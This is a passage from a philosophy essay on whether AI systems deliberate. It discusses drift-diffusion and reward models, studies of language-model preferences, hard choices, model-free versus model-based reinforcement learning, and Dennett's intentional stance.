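The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is nearly equal to its input when the input is small and approaches 1 when it is large. With *a* = σ = 1 and a clear difference in value, *v* = 1, the person picks the better option with probability 0.88 and takes 0.76 units of time on average. If the difference is a tenth as large, *v* = 0.1, the probability falls to 0.55, little better than chance, and the average time rises by about a third, to 1.00.

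The model represents a more careful person by moving the bounds apart. With *a* = 2 and the same small difference, the probability of picking the better option rises from 0.55 to 0.60, but the average time rises to 3.95. The person still makes a choice when the options are exactly equal, because the noise eventually carries the marker to one of the bounds.

In 2010, Ian Krajbich, Carrie Armel and Antonio Rangel added attention to the model, tracking people's eyes as they chose between snack foods. In their best fit, the food a person is not looking at counts for only about 30% of its value. Suppose she rates the food on the left 5 and the one on the right 4. While she looks left, the drift is proportional to 5 − 0.3 × 4 = 3.8, towards the left food. While she looks right, it is proportional to 0.3 × 5 − 4 = −2.5, so the marker moves towards the food she likes less. The balance shifts back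 and forth with her gaze, much as Hobbes described.

Bramhall could call this a noisy pair of scales, because the "evidence" in the model is a fluctuating signal of value and the person need not take anything as a reason. The model's success with snacks also does not show that people choose careers in the same way. Still, it gives the comparativist a process that could occur in a horse, takes time, and responds to how close the options are in value.

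The chess network, by contrast, does the same amount of computation whether its two best moves score 0.62 and 0.58 or 0.62 and 0.31. A language model that writes before answering can write more when a choice is close. A comparativist can answer that the chess network does not need extra time, because accumulating evidence protects against noise. If σ were zero, a person could set the bounds as close together as she liked and still always pick the better option. But the network's errors are systematic. If it overrates a pawn's defensive role, a second run on the same position gives the same wrong score, so more time would not help unless something in the computation changed.

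### Machines trained on comparisons

In one part of machine learning, comparing preferences is literally what the engineers are modelling. To train a chatbot with human feedback, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then fit a *reward model*, a network that gives each answer a number *r*, so that the numbers match the choices:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*_B − *r*_A))

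This is the Bradley–Terry formula, which underlies reward modelling for chatbots, according to Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. The predictions depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 5 to every reward would not change them. When a rater picks A, training raises *r*_A and lowers *r*_B. The lower the probability the model gave to that choice, the larger the changes. Once the rewards fit the ratings, the developers train the chatbot to write answers that receive high rewards.

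A reward difference of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, and a difference of 0.2 gives 0.55. These match the figures in the drift-diffusion example because the two formulas are the same, with 2*va*/σ² in place of the reward difference. So how often someone picks each of two options cannot show whether they accumulated evidence or compared two scores once. A researcher would need other data, such as decision times, to tell the two processes apart.

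The preferences in a reward model come from the raters, and the comparison takes place during training. The reward model scores answers one at a time, and a finished chatbot can reply to a user without running it. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Utility Engineering* against confusing such a model with a language model's own values.

Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, gives learned values a larger role. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to collect as much reward as possible, typically by teaching it the value of each action, which is a prediction of the total reward that will follow. In Sripada's account, an advanced agent's abilities to deliberate, plan and control itself arise from such learning, and he thinks it plausible that people are agents of this kind. If so, a sufficiently complex system of learned values can deliberate,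 and deliberation differs from preference comparison in scale, with the three-move program being among the smallest cases.

### Do language models have preferences to compare?

A comparativist who wants to count language models as deliberators must show that they have preferences. Mazeika and colleagues tested for preferences by forced choice. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" or a 10% fall in global poverty, and presented them in pairs to 23 models. The prompt asked which state of the world the model would prefer and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They typically asked each question ten times and put the outcomes in both orders.

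They then checked whether a single scale of utility could explain the answers. In their statistical model, each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), and the chance that the language model picks *x* over *y* is:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference into a probability. The scale predicted choices the researchers had held back better for more capable language models. Cycles, in which a model picks *x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*, fell below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of triples, since two of the eight possible patterns are cycles.

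The rankings from two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, also correlated strongly across seven languages, across changes in wording and labels, and when the prompt included a long stretch of irrelevant computer code. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. Some of the rankings were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives.

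Critics have questioned whether forced choice finds preferences or creates them. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, and also let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". Depending on the model, between 48.2% and 100% of the answers were neutral. When models could answer neutrally in these abstract comparisons, their non-neutral answers better predicted their forced choices in concrete dilemmas. For one large Llama model, the rank correlation between the two rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When the models could also answer neutrally in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. Models therefore seem to rank some values firmly, but in many comparisons they have no ranking unless they are forced to choose.

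Mazeika and colleagues have a partial defence. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first, though it always picked the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. They interpret the fixed "A" as a learned way of expressing indifference. Averaging over both orders turns it into a 50–50 split, which improves the fit. This handles indifference well, but "depends" may not mean indifference, since a person who says it may have firm preferences under each way of filling in the details.

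Chawla and colleagues raise a different doubt, about whether a language model has a single ranking. They had seven open-weight models compare 50 items in each of four domains, judging which of two jokes is funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which city has more inhabitants and which isotope has the longer half-life. They tested a condition that any single ranking must meet if every item has the same kind of noise. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A must beat C at least 70% of the time. The models broke this condition more often than sampling noise would explain, even when the wording and order of the options stayed the same.

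One proposal is that each model draws on several internally consistent rankings. Voting theory shows how this can produce cycles. If a model uses the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB a third of the time each, it will pick A over B, B over C and C over A, each two times out of three. In most cases, a mixture of up to five rankings predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and the half-lives.

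This is less direct evidence against Mazeika and colleagues than it may seem. Their statistical model gives every outcome its own variance, which alone can break the 70% condition. An outcome that ranks last but has a very uncertain utility will sometimes beat the best option on the list. But unequal variances cannot produce a cycle in which each option *usually* beats the next. Chawla and colleagues report such a cycle in OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, which chose to sacrifice an athlete over an executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. The seven models are mid-sized, though, and Mazeika and colleagues found that cycles become rarer as models grow more capable.

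Several rankings need not mean several sets of values, because models also produced several rankings in the factual tasks. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver 41st among the 50 cities by population in its dominant inferred ranking, but third in two others. Cities have only one correct order by population, so the differences here reflect confusion. Chawla and colleagues claim only that the models behave *as if* they had such orderings. Errors of judgment and plural values can look alike in choice data, and researchers have begun to estimate the two together. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, gives models fifteen kinds of choice test and fits a rule that allows for occasional random answers.

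For a follower of Hobbes, the most damaging result is that these rankings may not influence behavior. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first repeated the forced-choice procedure on seven newer models. A single utility scale predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, which supports the earlier finding of coherence. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a supposed competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other.

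Judges who could not see the promised outcome compared the two texts. The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The models could write better, since texts written with a plain instruction that good work mattered beat texts written without it 76.8% of the time. They also wrote worse when the promised outcome was generally harmful. People who care about an outcome usually try harder to bring it about, and Hobbes thought of an appetite as the beginning of a movement towards its object. A ranking that governs answers to "A or B?" but doesn't change effort is a preference in the thin sense, and perhaps only in that sense.

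A defender of this view could say that the experiment tested the wrong behaviour, because choosing between options is different from trying harder. A chess program that ranks moves perfectly does not try harder in important games either. This is a fair point about choice, but a defender who makes it gives up the claim that the models have anything like appetites, and appetites were what made Hobbes's comparison look like deliberation.

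### Choices that comparison does not settle

The main objection to comparativism is that some choices remain open even after all the comparisons have been made. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to decide between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother, who depended on him. The student could know exactly what each course would achieve and still find neither better than the other.

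Even when neither option is better, the two need not be equally good, as the *small-improvement argument* shows. Suppose the student learns that he would be slightly more useful to the Free French than he had thought. If the options had been exactly equal, this small improvement would make joining better. Yet he is likely to find the choice as open as before. So the options were not equal, even though neither was better.

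The philosopher Ruth Chang concludes that options can be *on a par*, a fourth way of comparing besides better, worse and equal. Others had concluded that such options cannot be compared at all. One of her examples is Mozart and Michelangelo, neither of whom seems more creative than the other or exactly as creative. Mozart is plainly more creative than a hopeless sculptor, and many small improvements in sculpting would lead from that sculptor to Michelangelo. Chang finds it implausible that one small improvement could turn two comparable artists into incomparable ones, so she concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too.

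When options are on a par, the reasons that the world provides do not settle the choice. Chang thinks a person can then create a new reason for one option by committing herself to it. Villiger follows her in calling these *will-based reasons*. He thinks AI can help people create them but cannot make the choice rational where the values of the options do not.

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, applies the small-improvement test to machines. He calls options *incommensurable* when neither is preferred and they are not equal, a broader category than Chang's, and he calls a choice between such options hard. He claims that agents built as optimisers cannot identify hard choices. One of the two main ways engineers make a system pursue several objectives is to weight the objectives and add them up, as a self-driving car's planner does with safety, comfort and progress. In any pair of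 options, one then scores higher or the two are equal, so incommensurability cannot occur.

The other way is to keep every *Pareto-optimal* option, meaning every option that no alternative beats on one objective without doing worse on another. This does not identify hard choices either, because two options can both be Pareto-optimal when they are equally good or when one is obviously better. Wang's example of the second case is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake.

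The chess program behaves as Wang says. If two moves tied at 0.62 and one rose to 0.621, the program would play that one every time. But this does not count against it as a chess player, because its moves serve a single end, as do those of a grandmaster who cares only about winning. She may need an hour to find the best move, but the choice is not hard because of any conflict between her values. The objection therefore shows at most that deliberation involves more than comparison, and does not settle whether the program deliberates about chess.

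Wang treats language models separately. He thinks a model asked to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona for a holiday plays the part of someone choosing and does not weigh objectives of its own. It can say the choice is hard, but its choices alone would not show whether it finds the cities incommensurable or equal, or is merely uncertain. GPT-4o's answers about the car illustrate the problem. The published example raises the $3,000 to $10,000, which is not a small improvement. If GPT-4o still answered "A" at $3,050, it would not be indifferent, but the cause might still be a crude sense of what a car is worth.

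Conflicts of value also limit what a model can learn from examples. Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, starts from the idea that true statements support one another. Someone who knows that New York is east of San Francisco can infer that San Francisco is west of New York, so a model could in principle fill gaps in its training data by inference. Queloz argues that truths about values are largely *asystematic*, meaning that they need not form a consistent and mutually supporting whole. A model that has read a thousand judgments about loyalty and freedom may therefore be unable to derive the right judgment about the student. He concludes that people should rely less on language models to deliberate for them about values, because such questions require more from the person who has to act. Although his argument is about whether to delegate decisions, it is also a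 problem for comparativists, because it suggests that there may be no complete ranking to consult.

### The comparativist's reply

Comparativists can deny that hard choices are a special kind of choice. Wang mentions and rejects a minority view that the student's options are either ranked or equal, but the student cannot tell how they compare. On this view, the small improvement leaves him undecided because it is smaller than his uncertainty. The drift-diffusion model would predict the same behaviour, since a slight change in *v* hardly affects a choice that noise dominates. This reply is easy to accept for snacks but harder to accept for the student, who does not seem to be missing any information that would settle the matter.

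A better reply is to have the system compare the options more than once. Wang himself explores such a design, based on a suggestion by Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz that options are incommensurable when it is permissible to rank them either way. The system uses several scoring rules with slightly different weights and has a preference only when they all agree. Suppose Lisbon scores 8 for affordability and 5 for architecture, while Barcelona scores 5 for affordability and 8 for architecture. The table shows what happens under two sets of weights as Lisbon gets cheaper.

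| Lisbon's affordability | Weights 0.6 affordability, 0.4 architecture | Weights 0.4 affordability, 0.6 architecture | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Lisbon 6.8, Barcelona 6.2 | Lisbon 6.2, Barcelona 6.8 | No preference |
| 8.5 | Lisbon 7.1, Barcelona 6.2 | Lisbon 6.4, Barcelona 6.8 | No preference |
| 10 | Lisbon 8.0, Barcelona 6.2 | Lisbon 7.0, Barcelona 6.8 | Lisbon |

The small improvement to 8.5 changes nothing, as the test requires, and the large one settles the choice. If a single rule had weighted both objectives equally, the cities would have tied at 6.5 and the small improvement would have broken the tie. So a system that only compares can *identify* a hard choice if it makes several comparisons and registers that they disagree. The language models that Chawla and colleagues studied may have several rankings, but their forced answers show no sign that they register the disagreement.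 A user who asks once gets one answer, with no indication that another ranking would have given the opposite one.

An agent can identify a hard choice without resolving it. Wang holds that the student resolves his choice only if he comes to prefer one course through deliberation, and so changes what he cares about. If he flipped a coin, he would act without having formed a preference. Wang knows of no technology that lets a machine revise its own objectives the way people do, since even systems that modify their reward functions follow a higher-level procedure that people designed.

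Hobbes would say that new thoughts of his mother alone, or of France occupied, arouse new appetites and aversions in the student until one of them is the last before he acts. A change in what the student cares about is then part of the same process, and Hobbes would not need to mention revision. This account does not distinguish a student who thinks his way to a preference from one whose mood happens to shift before the train leaves. A comparativist could locate the difference in preferences about preferences, such as the student's wish to be someone who keeps faith with his family. But those preferences can also conflict, and then the same choice arises at a higher level.

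Sripada's work suggests that people, like machines, may be unable to change their most basic aims. He argues that a reinforcement learner cannot use its learning to revise its reward function, because that function determines what counts as learning well. If the function rewards cheese and not grapes, the agent can end up with grapes by accident or ignorance, but cannot knowingly and competently choose them. Adding a higher-level function that selects among reward functions doesn't remove the limit, because the agent cannot revise the higher-level function either. Sripada considers it an open empirical question whether people are agents of this kind. If they are, the student facing a hard choice can discover which course his fixed aims favour, or be moved by chance, but he cannot fundamentally change those aims.

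## The view that deliberation is generating and testing alternatives

Sartre's student could also make his choice by imagining how each course would go. He pictures a training camp in England, then his mother alone in her flat, and notices how he reacts to each. The American philosopher John Dewey (1922), in *Human Nature and Conduct*, thought that deliberation consists of such trials, which he called "a dramatic rehearsal (in imagination)" of competing lines of action. Imagining an act first lets a person reject it before doing something that can't be undone.

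Dewey thought that people act from habit until a habit and a new impulse block each other. The person then imagines acting on each in turn, and the things she imagines encountering attract or annoy her much as real things would. She has chosen when she imagines a course, or a combination of several, that meets no further obstacle. Like Hobbes, Dewey starts from conflicting inclinations, and he says that people deliberate because they have too many preferences. But he thinks this imaginative rehearsal can produce a new preference. While picturing the camp, the student might realise that what he wants is to resist the occupation, and that he could do it from his mother's town.

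Dewey denied that deliberation is calculation. In the next chapter, he wrote that a person deliberating is no more like a clerk entering profits and losses in a ledger than an actor is. She reacts now to a situation she imagines, rather than estimating how pleased she will be later. The three-move program calculates like the clerk but doesn't rehearse. Definitions of deliberation in computer science often follow a similar sequence, in which a system generates options and tests them before acting, but the system scores the options with numbers instead of reacting to them.

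If deliberation is a sequence of generating and testing alternatives, a system either goes through it or does not, whether or not anyone can see it. An opaque network could therefore deliberate without its builders knowing, and a network could print excellent explanations of its choices without deliberating.

### Propose, promote, act

In 2022 the AI researcher Oliver Sourbut gave a definition of deliberation broad enough to cover animals, plants, parliaments and programs. He divides it into three functions, which together make up one decision:

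propose: state → one or more candidates

promote: state and candidates → a weight for each candidate

act: candidates and their weights → behaviour

In the chess program, the rules supply the candidate moves, the network weights them at 0.62, 0.58 and 0.31, and the last line of code plays the move with the largest weight. The definition does not require a single winner. For example, ants looking for food try many paths and leave more scent on the good ones, so traffic shifts towards those paths although no ant has compared them. Sourbut regards the colony as the deliberator and says the individual ants need not deliberate.

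Sourbut calls the process a *reaction* when there is only one candidate. A thermostat reacts, because it switches the heating on without weighing alternatives. A single step of gradient descent, the standard method of training networks, is also a reaction, because it computes one direction in which to adjust the parameters and moves them that way. Sourbut admits that a rock fits the definition too, as a system that always proposes doing what a rock would do. He reserves "proper" deliberation for cases with at least two candidates. The chess program therefore deliberates when it has three legal moves and reacts when it has one, although it runs the same code both times.

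Sourbut also distinguishes two ways of weighting candidates. A system can score each one separately, as the chess program does, or sort them by comparing them with one another, without scoring any of them. The difference matters when the comparisons form a cycle. Suppose a system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and chooses by knockout. If A meets B first, A wins and then loses to C. If B meets C first, B wins and then loses to A, so the order of the contests decides the outcome. A system that gives each candidate one fixed score avoids this problem, because numbers cannot be ranked in a cycle.

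Sourbut counts both methods as deliberation. He says reinforcement-learning controllers with a discrete set of actions fit his scheme "in a very basic way", and the three-move program chooses in the same way they do. So by his definition, the program deliberates by comparing preferences.

The definition also draws attention to where the candidates come from, whereas the views based on reasons and on preferences largely assume that the candidates already exist. Sourbut thinks that good proposals matter at least as much as good evaluation. Natural selection tests enormous numbers of mostly useless mutations, while gradient descent makes one well-aimed proposal at a time and can do as well with far fewer resources. A Go board has 361 points, so examining every continuation would take far too long. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, therefore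 used one network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning. The three-move program tests alternatives but hardly generates them, because it considers every move the rules allow instead of picking out promising ones.

### Stored values and look-ahead

A stricter version of the view requires a system to test each alternative by predicting what would follow from it. This version relies on the distinction in reinforcement learning between *model-free* systems, which choose from stored values, and *model-based* systems, which use a model of the environment to work out the consequences of their actions.

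The philosopher Patrick Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains the model-free case with Q-learning, a method that DeepMind used to train a network on Atari video games. The agent keeps an estimate Q(*s*, *a*) of the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. After each action, it adjusts the estimate according to the error:

error = *R* + γ Q(*s*′, *a*′) − Q(*s*, *a*)

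*R* is the reward it has just received, *s*′ is the new state, *a*′ is the action with the highest estimate in that state, and γ is a discount on later rewards.

Suppose an agent in one room can press a button for a reward of 1, which ends the episode, or pull a lever that gives no reward but opens a second room, where it can collect a reward of 10. All estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and the agent corrects half of each error. The first time it collects the 10, its estimate for doing so rises to 5. The next time it pulls the lever, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the lever's value rises to 2.25, which is more than the button is worth. With practice the lever's value approaches 9. The agent now passes up an immediate reward for a larger one later, though it has never worked out where the lever leads.

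Model-based and model-free agents start to behave differently when their environment changes. Suppose an experimenter puts each agent directly into the second room and lets it find that the reward has gone. Back in the first room, the model-based agent works out that the lever leads to an empty room and presses the button. The model-free agent still stores a value of about 9 for the lever, and has to pull it several more times before that value falls below 1.

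Psychologists use a similar test on people. In the experiments that *Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026) discusses, a person's first choice affects which options they are likely to get in the second. For example, the left door might usually lead to the red room and the right door to the blue one. Someone goes left, ends up in the blue room by chance, and wins a prize there. If she chooses from stored values, she will tend to go left again, because going left was followed by a prize. If she uses a model, she will go right, because that is the usual way to the blue room. People's choices in such tasks often reflect the probabilities linking the two stages, which the abstract presents as evidence that they plan by simulation.

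Some computer scientists call only model-based behaviour "deliberative". *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022), for example, uses the word this way and calls model-free behaviour habitual. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) records an older usage, in which deliberative agents search through possible behaviours and predict their consequences, traditionally with a symbolic model. *Free Will Belief as a consequence of Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) says such an agent searches for favourable sequences of actions without performing them, which Dewey also valued in the imagination.

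The chess program can look ahead if a programmer adds a few lines of code. For each move, the new code lists the opponent's replies and has the network score the player's best answer to each. Since the opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the player, the value of the move is the lowest of these scores:

value of *a* = min over replies *b* of [max over answers *c* of Q(*s*_ab, *c*)]

Here *s*_ab is the position after the move and the reply. The table gives invented scores for three replies to each move.

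| Move | Score without look-ahead | Scores after three replies | Value after the best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.62 | 0.66, 0.61, 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Second | 0.58 | 0.60, 0.57, 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Third | 0.31 | 0.35, 0.30, 0.22 | 0.22 |

The reply that brings the first move down to 0.40 is a queen check that wins a knight. With look-ahead, the program plays the second move. If every later position had thirty possible moves, the look-ahead would take 3 × 30 × 30 = 2,700 passes through the network instead of three.

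The network is unchanged and as opaque as before. On the stricter version of the view, the new program deliberates and the old one, as far as its code shows, did not. The difference is a loop in the code that anyone can read. An opaque network therefore need not prevent us from telling whether a program deliberates. However, a network might also have learned to search internally, and only experiments on its layers could show that.

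The score of 0.62 should already have reflected the queen check, because the network learned from Stockfish's estimates, which Stockfish produces by searching. If the network had learned perfectly, it would have scored the first move 0.40 from the start, and looking ahead would have changed nothing. Here, looking ahead corrects the network's mistakes. Someone might conclude that it only improves the scores, and that a system with good enough scores would lose nothing without it.

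### Does look-ahead give a system reasons?

In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin argues that artificial reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency. Those that search forward with a model are also capable of what he thinks we may reasonably call action for reasons. Such a system represents where its actions lead and how good the resulting states are, so it can act on facts that count in favour of an action, given its goals.

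In the chess example, the program that looks ahead represents the position after the queen check separately, and it rejects the first move because of that position's score. If the opponent's queen were pinned, making the check illegal, and the other scores stayed the same, the lowest score for the first move would be 0.61, and the program would go back to playing it. The program's choice therefore depends on the threat, and the code shows how. One complaint against the bare network was that a score of 0.62 rates a move without connecting it to any fact in its favour. Look-ahead supplies a connection of that sort, although Boghossian could reply that the program does not *take* the check to count against the move.

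Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, objects that Butlin has shown only that these systems have what psychologists call goal-directed control, meaning that they represent outcomes and their values separately from the actions that bring them about, and then combine the two. Dung grants that this is a real advance on habit, but thinks that reasons for action must be states of the whole agent. Otherwise the calculations by which the brain steers an arm towards a cup would count as acting for reasons, although the person can neither reflect on them nor experience them consciously. He proposes that an agent can act for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them, but he leaves open whether there are less sophisticated ways to do so.

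The arm is a good counterexample to the claim that *any* forward calculation gives an agent reasons. It is less damaging to the claim that forward calculation is deliberation, because someone who defines deliberation as a computation can say that the motor system deliberates about trajectories and the person does not. A drawback of this answer is that a person would then contain many deliberators, but Sourbut readily accepts this. He describes organisms as made up of many reactive and deliberative systems, and says that the algorithm matters, not the boundaries of the organism.

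*Plans, Planning, and Intention* goes further and concludes that planning is deliberation by simulation. It argues against Michael Bratman, whose account of agency gives intentions a special place. According to Bratman, forming an intention ends deliberation about what to do and starts reasoning about how to do it. But in a simulation, the agent chooses ends and means together, because the value of an end depends on the routes that lead to it. The program with look-ahead works this way, rather than first deciding to save its knight and then looking for a means.

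The chess network's failures suggest that an agent that simulates alternatives still needs intentions in Bratman's sense. The network could switch between winning plans and so fail to finish a won game. A player who had formed an intention to deliver one particular mate would have delivered it. Deeper search would also help, but people have limited time to search, and treating some questions as settled saves them from repeating the work at every move. So simulation may well be how an agent deliberates and still not replace the commitments that stop it from deliberating forever.

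### Intention without planning

Hal Ashton and Matija Franklin (2022), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that a system that never looks ahead can still have intentions, which some people would deny. They compare model-free choice to "System 1", the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for fast, intuitive thinking, and model-based choice to the slow, effortful "System 2". They warn that many psychologists doubt whether the mind really divides this way, and they use the comparison only as an analogy.

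Ashton and Franklin start from a definition of intention by the legal philosopher R. A. Duff. A person acts with the intention of bringing about an outcome if she wants the outcome, believes that her action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. The definition doesn't mention planning. If a reinforcement learner's reward function rewards the outcome, one could say that the agent wants it. During training the agent came to favour the action because it tended to produce the outcome, and they suggest that this history could stand in for the belief and for acting on it.

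They admit that this may stretch the word "belief" too far, since an agent without a model cannot tell what its action will do. They turn to another test of Duff's, on which an agent intends an effect if it would consider the action a failure without that effect. A model-free agent with a value function can register that things went worse than expected. In the example of the two rooms, the agent that pulls the lever and finds nothing gets a negative error. The test fits this case fairly well, but the error only indicates that the reward was missing, not which effect the agent intended.

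Ashton and Franklin also rely on what philosophers have said about human habits. Donald Davidson held that people do not deliberate every time they act intentionally. Markus Schlosser argues that a habitual action can be intentional as long as an intention that the person *could* bring to consciousness starts and guides it. This condition suits people better than model-free agents, which have no evident way to bring anything to consciousness. Ashton and Franklin concede that such an agent cannot explain its own actions. They cautiously suggest that it may have intentions only when considered together with the environment in which it learned.

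Even if they are right, they have not shown that model-free agents deliberate. They describe the trained agent as looking up an action without reflection. But their argument does cast doubt on the inference from "it did not deliberate" to "it did not mean to". An agent could pull the lever in order to get the reward, in some modest sense of "in order to", without having evaluated any alternative by its consequences.

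### Skilled action without forethought

People often act without looking ahead, and the stricter definition may exclude these actions. Stephen Butterfill, in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, gives the example of running for a bus. We might run because we think that we can reach it before it leaves, or that the driver might see us and wait. More likely, we feel only dismay at the thought of missing it and do not consider why we should run. The action is still purposive, as are a grandmaster's instant moves in a one-minute game, which are better than the moves most people find after an hour.

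Nathaniel Daw notes in *Model-based reinforcement learning as cognitive search* that one of the most successful theories of how the brain chooses actions involves no search. In that theory, dopamine signals work like the error in Q-learning, and animals learn sequences of actions through reinforcement, one step at a time. Daw also considers model-based theories that would include search. If both kinds of process operate in the same brain, a person may deliberate about one choice and not about the next, with no outward difference.

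Defenders of look-ahead can reply that these actions are intentional and skilled but not deliberate. This fits ordinary English, since nobody says that the runner deliberated. If Arpaly and Schroeder are right, she can still be responding to reasons, so defenders can say she didn't deliberate without denying her anything important.

Skilled people may also have a model without consulting it, as when a taxi driver who knows a city well turns left out of habit. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) reports a recent proof that any system able to pursue distant goals in complicated surroundings must, in effect, be able to predict accurately how those surroundings will behave, however it learned. A system that only looked up stored answers would cope badly with goals it had never met. If this is right, the most capable "model-free" agents do have models in some sense. But the stricter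 definition also requires an agent to search with its model.

The stricter view has more difficulty with choices that do not depend on consequences. Suppose Jill is wondering whether to help a friend move house and remembers that she promised to. She has considered an alternative and rejected it, which looks like deliberation, but she was thinking about the past and made no forecast. A defender can reply that she did make a small forecast, that staying at home would break her promise. This saves the definition by counting any description of what she would be doing as "predicting the result". Look-ahead then no longer means what it meant in chess, where it involved working out moves that the opponent had not yet made.

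### Deliberating over every word

The looser definition has the opposite problem, since it seems to count too much as deliberation. A language model scores every token in its vocabulary, and the program then picks one. The tokens are candidates and the scores are their weights, so by Sourbut's definition a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would seem to deliberate over 100,000 options even to write a common word like "the".

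Sourbut says that most generative systems produce their outputs reactively, with a single idea and no evaluation of others. But he also says one could make a case for counting a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, as deliberating if it settles on one category at its last stage. A language model is a classifier of this kind at each token, with tokens as its categories. Computing all the scores in a single pass does not rule it out, because Sourbut allows a system to evaluate its candidates in parallel.

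One way to narrow the definition is to require that the candidates be actions and the system an agent. Under Butlin's criterion, an agent learns to use the effect its outputs have on its later inputs. A reinforcement learner does this, as when the agent in the example learned to pull a lever that earned nothing in itself. A network that labels photographs learns the correct output for each picture separately, and its answer has no effect on which picture comes next. Butlin concludes that reinforcement learners are agents and that systems which learn from correct answers are not.

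This would exclude spam filters, but probably the chess network too. Ruoss and colleagues trained it on Stockfish's answers, and its outputs during training never affected which position it received next. Another network might reach exactly the same parameters by playing against itself and learning from the results. Only this second network would have learned in the way that Butlin thinks makes an agent. Someone who thinks that deliberation is a computation cannot easily accept this distinction, because the two networks would make the same calculation on every position and differ only in how they were trained.

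Another reply is to accept that choosing a word is a trivial sort of deliberation, and to ask how much deliberation a system does. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Joyce Chai and Peter Railton, 2026) treats agency as a profile of several capacities that come in degrees. Three of these are assigning expected values to the available behaviours, selecting a behaviour based on those values, and forming and carrying out sequences of actions over time. The three-move program has the first two in a narrow form and little of the third, which look-ahead would begin to supply. This profile describes the program more informatively than a yes or no. The word "deliberation" also matters less, since people who agree on the profile can disagree about the word without disagreeing about what the program does.

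A more promising reply looks for alternatives in the text a language model writes, not in its choice of each token. When a model writes out three chess moves, finds fault with two and names the third, the relevant alternatives are the moves. Each token may come from something close to a reaction while the whole text generates and tests alternatives, just as an ant colony can deliberate although its ants do not. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) suggests how a system might learn to do this without anyone programming it. In its mathematical model, an agent can take steps that change only its own internal state, and learning from reward alone can lead it to take them when they improve the action it finally chooses. Experiments are needed to establish whether a language model's written steps affect its choice.

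But if whether a system deliberates depends on the level at which one looks, the claim that it does or does not needs qualifying. The same run of a model is 100,000-way deliberation at the level of tokens and three-way deliberation at the level of moves, and an observer who looks only at the final answer may find a single reaction. Sourbut grants that assigning an algorithm to a system is partly arbitrary, because any such description leaves out most of the detail. Whether a network can be said to implement one algorithm rather than another is a further problem.

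He defends his descriptions by their usefulness. Someone who describes an ant colony as searching for food can predict what will happen if she moves the food or some of the ants. The description works in most places on Earth, though it would fail on the surface of the sun, where the ants would soon die. This defence is sensible, but it changes the view, because the description is now justified partly by its predictions and not only by the steps the system performs. A sceptic can then ask why the steps should matter if a simpler description predicts the behaviour just as well.

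## The view that the description is justified by what it predicts

Anyone who plays against a chess computer can predict many of its moves without knowing its code. They assume that it is trying to win and knows where the pieces are, work out the best move in that position, and expect the computer to make it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this taking the *intentional stance*. It means treating something as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly.

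A physicist could in principle predict a machine by calculating the next state of every circuit, but that would take far too long. An engineer could assume that the machine works as its designers intended, as people do with an alarm clock. But nobody designed the chess network's way of scoring positions, so the intentional stance is often the most practical way to predict a learned system, apart from running a copy of it.

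Dennett thought that a system has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and over a wide range of circumstances, whatever its internal workings. For example, a programmer remarked that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark helped to predict the program's play, and Dennett thought it was true, although nothing like it was written in the code. On this view, we can decide whether the program deliberates without first explaining how the score of 0.62 arose.

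### When a pattern is real

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett argued that the intentional stance works because behaviour contains patterns, and that a pattern is real if some description of the data, even one that allows for errors, is shorter than a complete list of the data. This was his answer to the objection that usefulness is a poor test of truth, since fictions are sometimes useful.

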